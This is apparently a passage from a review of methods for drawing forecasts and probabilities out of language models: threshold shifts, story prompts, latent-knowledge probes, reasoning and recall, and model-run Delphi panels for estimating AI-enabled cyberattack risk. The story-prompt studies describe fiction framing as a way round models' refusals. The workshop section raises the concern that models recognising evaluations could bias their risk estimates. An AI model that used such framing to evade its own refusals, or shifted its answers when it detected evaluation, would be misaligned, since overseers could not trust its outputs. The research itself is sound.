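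Several of these can be true at once. Leaked outcomes are especially easy to mistake for skill, because a prompt that helps a model recall facts will also help it recall what happened. If a prompt improves the Brier score by 0.05 on questions from before the training cutoff but not on later ones, it has probably helped the model recall the outcomes, which is no use for questions that are still open.

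### A model that always answered Yes

The clearest example of a moved number comes from a logic test. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and each of the others had one change that made it wrong. The model answered Yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

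Its token probabilities contained much more information. The researchers subtracted the model's raw score for "No" from its raw score for "Yes". This difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. But it was above zero for all 1,200, so "Yes" was always the more probable answer. Raising the threshold for a "Yes" increased accuracy to 81.0% on types of argument that the researchers had not used to set it.

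Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. On the 1,120 conclusions in this comparison, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.9%, but AUROC only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples mostly moved the scores towards the threshold, though anyone looking only at accuracy would think the model had become much better at logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, well above what a better threshold could achieve, so reasoning did more than move the scores.

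A larger model, Qwen3-8B, got 84.8% right when it answered freely, but 113 of its replies contained neither "Yes" nor "No". Accuracy on the other replies was 93.7%. A prompt that made the model always answer "Yes" or "No" could raise its score by several points without drawing out any more knowledge.

### Story prompts

Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tested whether fiction can bring out forecasts that a model won't give directly. In 2023, they used two versions of ChatGPT whose training data officially ended in September 2021. The direct prompt listed the nominees for a 2022 Academy Award and asked who was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants sent each prompt 50 times. The table shows how often the answer named the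 actual winner.

| Award | ChatGPT-3.5, direct | ChatGPT-3.5, story | ChatGPT-4, direct | ChatGPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | at most 32% | at most 31% | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

Much of the improvement for Best Actor came from getting ChatGPT-4 to name one person. When asked directly, it did so in only about 26 of 100 replies, and 19 of those named Will Smith, who won. Counting only those single-name replies raises the direct prompt's share of correct answers from 19% to 73%, which closes 54 of the 78 points between it and the story prompt. For Best Actress, the same calculation raises the share from 13% to 22%, which closes only 9 of 29 points.

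The rest of the gap is hard to interpret. A story needs one winner, so a modest preference for one nominee may produce the same name nearly every time. That makes the share of stories in which a nominee wins a poor estimate of that nominee's chances. The test also covers only five events, because 100 answers about one award are evidence about only one event.

Pham and Cunningham checked for leaked outcomes by asking about other events from 2022, including lottery numbers and the last four teams in a college basketball tournament. Both models failed with both kinds of prompt. This makes a large leak less likely but can't rule out traces of the Oscar results in the training data. ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 had the same official cutoff, but ChatGPT-4's stories named the right supporting actor 100% of the time and ChatGPT-3.5's did so 2% of the time. Either a leak or better use of the same information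 could explain this difference.

Results for the economy were weaker. Both models refused every direct request for inflation and unemployment figures, so there were no direct forecasts to compare with those in the stories. When ChatGPT-4 wrote a lecture by an unnamed economist, its inflation figures were mostly wrong. When it wrote a speech by Jerome Powell, then the chair of the US Federal Reserve, the unemployment figures followed the actual decline closely, but the inflation figures were closer to a survey of consumers' expectations than to actual inflation. Adding the fact that Russia had invaded Ukraine made the inflation and unemployment figures less accurate.

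Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, compared the two kinds of prompt on 464 questions from Metaculus. Twelve models answered each question five times per prompt, with the same news articles. The story prompt asked for a short script set after the outcome was known, in which two famous forecasters state the probability their models had given. These are some of the Brier scores, based on the median of the five answers:

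| Model | Direct, 334 questions | Story, 334 questions | Direct, 130 questions | Story, 130 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
| Average of all 12 models | 0.183 | 0.223 | 0.184 | 0.214 |

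The direct prompt did better for 11 of the 12 models on the larger set of 334 questions and for 10 on the smaller set of 130. For the smaller set, Lu saved the news on the day each question opened, so the articles couldn't reveal the outcome. For the larger set, Lu collected the news later and filtered it by date, which could have let some outcomes leak through. Direct forecasts scored about the same on both sets, so there is no sign of a large leak. But the sets contained different questions, and for a single model the difference in score between them has a margin of error of nearly 0.04, so a smaller leak could have gone undetected.

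The prompts differed in more than the use of fiction. The direct prompt asked for a long analysis with base rates and arguments on both sides, while the script had to be under 150 words and featured forecasters who were never wrong. Some of the loss also came from shifted probabilities. In their stories, the two Claude models gave about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time, an error that recalibration could partly correct. Lu doesn't report AUROC, so we don't know how much of the loss came from this shift.

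The two studies suggest that stories helped mainly by getting around refusals. Pham and Cunningham found large gains where the direct prompt often produced no usable answer, and Lu found losses where the direct prompt required a number. This explanation is the most likely one but isn't certain, because the studies used different models, questions and news. There is little reason to use a story prompt with a model that answers direct questions.

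### Measuring hidden knowledge

Researchers can also look for latent knowledge inside a model. They record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and train a probe, a small statistical model, to predict from them whether an answer is right. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used this method to measure how much more a model holds than its outputs show. They score every candidate answer to a question and calculate

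*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one)/(all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

The score can come from the model's token probabilities or from a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if *K* is clearly higher with the probe than with any score based on token probabilities.

In one example, the question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses"), which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate them put the right answer first in three pairs. Ranking them by the probability that it would answer "True" when asked whether the candidate was right did so in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

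Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, *K* was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on token probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer.

This knowledge is hard to use. Picking the best of the 1,000 answers with the probe raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to lists that lacked it, accuracy reached 32.0%. The "True" question beat the other scores based on token probabilities in every test. A requester who can see these probabilities may therefore get more from a model by having it judge a list of candidate answers than by having it produce one. Asking the model to write out its scores worked poorly.

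Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the token probabilities. In their logic test, a probe improved on the difference between the Yes and No scores by 0.076 in AUROC for the smallest model and by only 0.008 for Qwen3-8B. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as the probes or better.

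A general lean towards Yes can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because *K* compares answers to the same question, so any constant lean cancels out. The tasks also differed. The logic test supplied all the premises, while the factual questions required the model to recall something rare, so hidden knowledge may be a larger problem for recall than for judging a text in the prompt.

A probe can succeed without detecting something that only the model knows. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's for the same question. In mathematics, both were about equally good at predicting whether the first model was correct, even when the two models disagreed. *LUMOS* (2026) notes that this kind of research rarely checks what the model's training data contained.

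### How reasoning improves recall

Newer models seem to fail at recalling facts more often than at storing them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that leading models had encoded nearly all the facts in their test but often failed to recall them. With reasoning, the models recalled a substantial share of the facts they had otherwise missed.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested why reasoning helps with simple factual questions, which don't need to be worked out in steps. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows the share of right answers on two sets of questions:

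| Before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated phrase | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Most of the gain for a single answer therefore came from extra computation, regardless of the text's content. Using the phrase only once helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, though, results improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

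Real reasoning had a larger lead when the researchers gave the model up to 100 attempts and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. To find out why, they extracted the facts the model had recalled, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in a prompt with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain and worked better than filler of similar length. In one case, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the earlier ones. However, a right answer among 100 attempts is of limited use unless the requester can tell which one it is.

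Recalled facts can also be false. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when all the recalled facts were true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when comparing answers to the same question. A prompt that asks a model to recall a base rate carries the same risk.

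Encouraging a model to reason adds little if it already does so. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" improved recall by 0.8% on average, while preventing the models from reasoning made recall 6.9% worse. Wording also had small effects in the 38-prompt study.

### Reading a forecast from internal states

These studies of recall concern facts with definite answers. For numerical forecasts, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B several series of numbers and trained probes to predict the number the model would give next, before it had written a digit. They sampled 100 answers per series to get the range the model might give. The probes' 90% intervals contained about 91% of these samples.

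The probes recovered the forecast the model was about to write, with no sign of a more accurate one inside the model. Their mean squared error against the real next value was 0.0562, compared with 0.0555 for the average of the model's answers. They also worked less well on unfamiliar data. When they were trained only on artificial series, their 90% intervals contained only 67.7% of the model's answers on real series.

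Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's internal confidence affects what it does. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option not to answer. Then they pushed its activations along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence cases. The model declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

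The researchers attribute about two thirds of this effect to changes in confidence and about a quarter to a change in the model's rule for declining. This split is less informative than it looks, because their measure of confidence includes the probability the model assigns to the option to decline, which largely determines whether it declines. Still, the experiment shows that changing these internal states changes the model's behaviour.

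The study also compared a model's written confidence with the token probability of its answer. The two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 in the four models tested, and each helped to predict when the model would decline to answer. Probes on Gemma's activations could predict both measures, largely from different information. But the activations predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.62 from token probabilities.

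### One belief or many

A model may have a single underlying estimate for each question, which prompts bring out with more or less distortion, or the prompt may partly create the estimate. Which of these is true affects what a requester can report. Writing "the model thinks the risk is 20%" assumes a single belief, an assumption the requester can avoid by writing "the model gives 20% with this prompt."

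The logic test gives the best evidence that a model holds a single belief across prompts. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order. Accuracy depended almost entirely on how far the scores lay from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the ranking of valid and invalid conclusions changed much less. Correcting the threshold for each prompt reduced the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy across prompts from 10.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

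Even answers that look completely wrong can contain the right information. When "B" stood for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, Qwen3-4B's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, which means the model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but swapped the letters.

The same study also contains evidence against a purely fixed belief. The four worked examples hardly changed the smallest model's AUROC, but the rank correlation between its scores with and without them was 0.79. If the examples had only moved the threshold, the correlation would have been 1. They must have changed the order of the conclusions, with improvements and mistakes nearly cancelling out in the AUROC.

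Forecasts give the prompt more room to shape the answer. ChatGPT-4's inflation figures changed when Powell replaced an unnamed economist as the speaker, though the economy was the same. In the complement tests by Imel and Qi, averaging 80 answers barely reduced Llama's inconsistency, so asking about an event and asking about its complement led to different estimates. A reasoning model also bases its answer partly on the facts it recalls, and a different prompt may bring up different facts.

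A single belief therefore seems a good approximation when a model judges a text it has been given. It is less convincing for a forecast. If the model has never encountered the question, its training data can't contain a ready-made probability, so it has to construct one from what it recalls and what the prompt supplies. Nobody seems to have run the 90-combination test on forecasts, so this conclusion could change.

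A requester can test the assumption for a particular set of questions by sending each one twice with each of two prompts and converting the probabilities to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Let *r*ᴀ and *r*ʙ be the correlations between the repeat runs of each prompt. If both prompts express the same belief with only a shift, a change of scale and independent random variation, the correlation between a run of A and a run of B should be about

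√(*r*ᴀ × *r*ʙ)

If the repeat-run correlations are 0.90 and 0.85, the expected correlation between the two prompts' answers is 0.87. If the measured correlation is near 0.87, a single belief is enough to explain the answers, whether or not that belief is accurate. If it is 0.60, the prompts lead the model to judge the questions differently, and recalibration can't turn one set of answers into the other. The requester should then report the results for both prompts and use resolved questions to find out which one gives better forecasts.

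## Estimating risks that cannot be checked directly

Some probabilities can never be given a useful Brier score. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Ten years without such an epidemic would hardly help to choose between these figures, because the chance of that is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher one.

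Other estimates depend on conditions that may never occur exactly as described, such as the chance that a criminal group with a particular AI system breaks into a company with particular defences. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi* that even a real attack would reveal little about this chance, since one success or failure is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Analysts still need these numbers for risk models, which combine estimates of how often people attempt something harmful, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

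### The Delphi method

The research institute RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect such judgements from experts. OTexts' *The Delphi method* describes the usual stages:

1. A facilitator assembles a panel and sends everyone the same question.
2. Each expert returns an estimate with reasons.
3. The facilitator summarises the answers for the whole panel. In the classical version, the summary names nobody.
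4. The experts revise their estimates or keep them. The facilitator can repeat the summary and revision until the panel agrees closely enough.
5. The facilitator combines the final estimates.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a method called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts discuss their first estimates and then revise them once. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range.

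*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. Even a panel this large can be wrong. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger".

### Replacing the experts with models

Lorenz and Fritz kept this process but gave every role to a language model:

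1. Software sends the question and the evidence to five panellists. They all run on the same model, but each has a different persona in its system message, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.
2. Each panellist independently gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
3. A model acting as mediator summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. It doesn't identify the panellists or recommend a number.
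4. Each panellist reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate.
5. Software combines the final estimates, using the mean in most cases and the median when a few very large values would distort the mean.

A second-round request might look like this (the case is invented):

```
You are one of five experts on an anonymous panel. Your job is
to study how attackers have behaved in the past.
Question: A criminal group has entered a company's network. What
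is the probability that it reaches the backups unnoticed?
Evidence: [the same text as in round 1]
Your first estimate: 40%. [your reasons from round 1]
Summary of round 1: The estimates ran from 25% to 60%, with a
mean of 41%. Higher estimates cited a small security team. Lower
ones cited separate passwords for the backups. One expert
assumed that the attack happens at night.
Revise or confirm your estimate. Give the lowest plausible value,
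the highest plausible value, your best guess and your reasons.
```

The last sentence of the summary matters because experts who picture different situations are answering different questions.

Model panels are far cheaper and faster than human ones. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by the non-profit SaferAI, a human panel for one cyberattack scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. Lorenz and Fritz put the same panel's questions to GPT-5.1 in 11 minutes for about $11.

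### A test with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panellists on numbers they could check: the success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They removed one success rate at a time and asked the panellists to estimate it from the others. The table gives the results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, with errors in percentage points:

| Test set | Correlation with true rates | Average error | Error from guessing the average of the other agents |
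|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench (10 agents, 3 kinds of task) | 0.97 and 0.95 | 5.7 and 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench (20 agents) | 0.97 and 0.98 | 4.5 and 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym (23 agents) | 0.91 and 0.93 | 5.6 and 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panellists' ranges were much less reliable than their estimates. The ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test set.

These correlations don't show that the Delphi process works, because each estimate was the mean of a single round, with no summary or revision. The BountyBench correlations are also inflated. Agents repaired 25% to 90% of the software flaws but detected at most 12.5%, so knowing only the kind of task is enough to produce a fairly high correlation. Within one kind of task, the average correlation was 0.71.

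The estimates depended heavily on whether the agents were identified. When the researchers withheld the names and descriptions of both the agents and the test sets, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Negative values are unsurprising in this test because removing a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so a forecaster who always guesses that average gets a correlation of −1. Identifying the agents restored most of the accuracy, but describing the test set barely helped.

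Memorised scores explain little of this. When the models had to state the Cybench scores from memory, their average errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points. On agents whose scores came out after the models' training cutoffs, the panels' errors were 5.3 and 6.7 points, only slightly larger than on the full set. But some of the agent descriptions written for the test contain hints about the scores, such as "lower success" for Gemini 1.5 Pro and "higher success rate" for Claude 4 Opus. Hints like these could have helped with new agents too.

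### Three comparisons with human panels

The researchers next compared full two-round model panels with three studies of human experts. In the first study, from early 2025, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that someone could develop malware with help from AI systems of different abilities. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points on average, so GPT-5.1 differed from the second panel by at least 11.6. Because two similar panels disagreed this much, GPT-5.1's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate.

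The second study is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine experts estimated ten quantities in a model of ransomware attacks on small companies, at five levels of AI ability. The model panels' medians were close to the experts' for probabilities, but not for counts. These are the final medians at the highest level of AI ability, with the total calculated from the other two rows:

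| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two models' totals differ by a factor of 19. Their written reasons don't explain the gap, because both panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement.

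In the third study, published in 2019, 22 experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 with strong warming, the models' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the experts' 120 mm. For 2300, GPT-5.1's estimate was still about half the experts', while Claude Opus 4.1's was close to theirs.

Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 newer measurements, which showed that ice loss after 2018 had stayed within a few tenths of a millimetre of the earlier trend. The model's median estimate for 2300 fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. The researchers don't claim that it fell by the right amount. A test like this can show only that an estimate responds to evidence.

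### The ransom question

On one ransomware question, both model panels gave much lower figures than the experts. The background sheet said 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks, which could mean either $550,000 or 30% of that, $165,000. The experts used the larger figure, while four of the five panellists in each model panel started from the smaller one.

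The discussion made Claude Opus 4.1's estimates worse. Only one of its panellists interpreted the question as the experts did, and that panellist cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the summary showed that its answer was an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 panellist kept its answer on the grounds that the others had probably mixed the ransom with the chance of payment.

When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask for the amount paid by victims who do pay, every panellist's estimate for the lowest level of AI ability was within 6% of $550,000. The new wording is clearer regardless of what the experts answered. But the researchers found the problem because the models' estimates differed from the experts', and most users of a model panel will have no human answers to compare. They can still check whether first-round estimates fall into separate groups. With the original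 wording, one GPT-5.1 panellist answered $560,000 and the others $171,000 to $180,000. When estimates split like this, the mediator should ask the panellists how they understood the question before reporting an average.

### Why five personas are not five experts

Using different personas added little variety to the estimates. In the ransomware study, first-round estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while those from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In the malware study, replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the panel's estimates by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

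Close agreement at the end of a discussion is therefore a poor sign of certainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from disagreement between base models.

Discussion also seems to improve accuracy only when the panellists run on different models. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. They scored the forecasts by log loss, which is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better. When all three models had the same background information, groups of different models improved from 0.501 to 0.481 (p = 0.017, uncorrected for testing four set-ups). For groups of three copies of one model, log loss rose from 0.525 to 0.545, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers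 suspect that copies share the same errors and so give each other little new information.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found the same pattern with longer discussions. Three small models from different companies estimated the number of disks in a jar, reviewed research papers and forecast World Cup results. Discussion reduced the error in all three tasks. For the jars, the squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 for the average of a group's first answers to 0.164 for its agreed answer. Discussion did not reduce the error in groups of identical models.

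A panel of two personas on each of three models is therefore probably better than six personas on a single model. The results should show each model's estimates separately, especially for counts. The mean of 27 and 175 criminal groups is 101, and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 69, but a reader can't see from either figure how far apart the models were.

### The cybersecurity study's own model panel

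Murray and colleagues also built a model panel of five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used one round because a second had not significantly changed the quality of the estimates. For the ransomware scenario, the panel's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the panel's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

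Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the experts, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher counts for the same scenario. The same correction would not work for both models, even though the same company makes them.

The panel's estimates varied less than the experts'. Murray and colleagues note that this could reflect genuine agreement or a lack of diversity among the personas. The later results on personas favour the second explanation.

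Some of the panel's estimates also fell as the AI system in the question became more capable. The prompt described the hardest task the system could solve and said it could solve all the easier ones too, so a harder task should never lower the estimated help to attackers. The researchers suggest that the estimates may have followed each task's relevance to the attack, or that their own ranking of the tasks was wrong. The experts may have avoided such reversals because they saw all the task descriptions at once. Software can detect reversals without any outcome data, and finding one is a reason to reread the tasks before changing the estimates.

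### How errors multiply

The study calculates expected annual damage as

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. For five steps, the probability of success is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

where each *p* is the probability that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones have. Suppose every step has a true probability of 0.60:

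| Error in all five estimates | Estimate for each step | Estimate of *P* | Error in *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.078 | None |
| 6% too low | 0.564 | 0.057 | 27% too low |
| 15% too low | 0.510 | 0.035 | 56% too low |
| 15% too high | 0.690 | 0.156 | 101% too high |

Errors partly cancel if they are independent. Five independent errors of about 6% would typically put *P* off by about 13% (√5 × 6%). But if one model makes all five estimates and errs in the same direction each time, the errors compound as in the table. Murray and colleagues saw this in their espionage scenario. The model panel estimated that current AI tools would slightly hinder skilled attackers, and small decreases in several factors combined to produce a large fall in total risk.

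When the probabilities of an attack's steps will be multiplied together, the prompt for each step should say explicitly that the attack has succeeded at every earlier step. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the rest succeed with probability 0.3. The average for each step is 0.60, and multiplying five of these averages gives 0.078. The true probability of completing all five steps is (0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵)/2, or 0.30, because most attackers who reach the later steps are skilled. Murray and colleagues asked their experts to assume that the previous step had succeeded. If an expert takes this to mean only that one step, the product is 0.19, which is still too low.

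The order of averaging and multiplying can also change the result. Suppose one panellist gives 0.9 to each of two steps and another gives 0.1 to each. Averaging the steps first gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying each panellist's numbers first gives 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Murray and colleagues avoid mixing experts' answers by taking all the values in each run of their simulation from one randomly chosen expert.

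A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that it would be better to ask experts directly for the total annual damage, because they could then allow for effects that the formula omits, such as profitable attacks attracting more criminals and heavy losses leading companies to improve their defences. The commenter added that if experts agree on every small question but not on the total, the small questions hide the real disagreement.

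Jakub Krys, who worked on the study, replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a broad question may lead each of them to imagine a different scenario. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from. Krys accepted that multiplying them could cancel any accuracy gained from the narrow questions, and said the team hoped to use both methods and compare them. With a panel of models, using both takes little extra work. If the product of the separate estimates is $2 million a year and the direct estimate is $40 million, either the formula omits something important or one of the estimates needs to be rechecked.

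### Do the tests justify using the estimates?

Lorenz and Fritz argue that when a quantity has no known value, an estimator is fit for use only if it is accurate on similar quantities that can be checked and responds sensibly to evidence. They treat agreement with experts and relevant reasoning as further support. They conclude that model panels pass these tests and are suitable for filling in a risk model from supplied evidence, though they accept that no such test can be final proof.

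The step from benchmark scores to attacks is the weakest. In the benchmark test, the panellists had the scores of many similar agents on the same tasks. A risk model has no comparable data on attacks, and real attackers choose their targets while defenders respond. A model that doubled every attack probability because it overestimated how well success in exercises carries over to real networks could still predict benchmark scores perfectly and raise its estimates when the evidence gets worse. Lorenz and Fritz's results are least reassuring for distant dates and open-ended counts, because there is little data to constrain those estimates.

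Agreement with experts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Both cybersecurity studies came out after the models' training cutoffs, so the models can't have memorised the answers. But the models learned from much of the same published material that experts read, and may have picked up the same mistakes. In the ransomware study, experts and models were given the same estimates of risk without AI. An estimator that repeated those figures would be close to the experts' estimates wherever the experts expected AI to make little difference. The 6% average gap would be more informative if it were compared with the gap for such an estimator.

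Lorenz and Fritz reply that the lack of a known answer is a problem for every expert panel, including human ones. They add that a model panel leaves a full record and can be rerun when someone finds an unclear question or new evidence. These are good reasons to use model panels to find faults in a risk model, but they aren't evidence that the panels' numbers are accurate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures from their study for decisions at this stage.

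### The 2026 workshop

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the cybersecurity study, report on a workshop with 22 experts. They see promise in model panels because suitable human experts are scarce and expensive, but they also object that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks are being measured. As models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their answers could become biased in ways that are hard to detect. Policymakers may also trust a model panel less than a human one, even if it is equally accurate.

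Jackson and colleagues recommend using model panels within a structured process such as Delphi, with human oversight. For research, they prioritize comparing models over comparing prompts, which fits the evidence on personas. They also suggest testing parts of a risk model by experiment. In an uplift study, for example, novices attempt a task with or without an AI system, and researchers can compare the measured difference with the panel's estimate before adding it to the model.

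The other recommendations concern the risk model as a whole. Its builders should record the evidence behind each assumption and update the model when that evidence changes. They should vary each uncertain input to see how much the result depends on it. Independent evaluators should check the work. Several risk models with different structures are better than one. Developers should share the general structure widely but share sensitive details only with trusted bodies.

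Human review needs testing too. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the researchers altered three of 12 probabilities, and the reasons for those three, before sending all 12 to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, but anyone who relies on people to catch a model panel's mistakes can run the same test.

Jackson and colleagues also say that the evidence an estimate needs depends on what it is used for. A security measure that halves the probability of success halves the expected damage whether there are 8,370 attempts a year or 157,500. The disagreement between GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 therefore doesn't affect a comparison between that measure and one that cuts the probability by a third. But it matters a great deal to a regulator who wants to know whether the expected damage is above a fixed limit.
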